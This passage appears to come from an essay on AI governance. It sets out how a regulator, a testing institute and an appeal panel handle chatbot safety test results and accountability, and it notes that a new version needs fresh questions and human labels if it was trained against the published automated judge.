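The regulator can block a chatbot that has passed if it sees a danger that the test missed, but it has to give its reasons. To turn a failure into a pass, the company has to show the appeal panel a specific error, such as an outdated dose in a pharmacist's list. The institute then corrects that error for every chatbot it has tested. Making failures harder to overturn than passes will sometimes delay a product that would have helped people. But commercial pressure mostly pushes towards release, and a general power to excuse failures would bring back the discretion that the deposited rule was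 meant to limit.

If the chatbot later harms someone, the regulator can question the executive about the decision to release it and the institute about the test. The company can't defend itself by saying the judge passed the answer, because the judge had no authority to approve it. Testing the next version of the chatbot requires new questions and new human labels, especially if the company trained it with the published judge.
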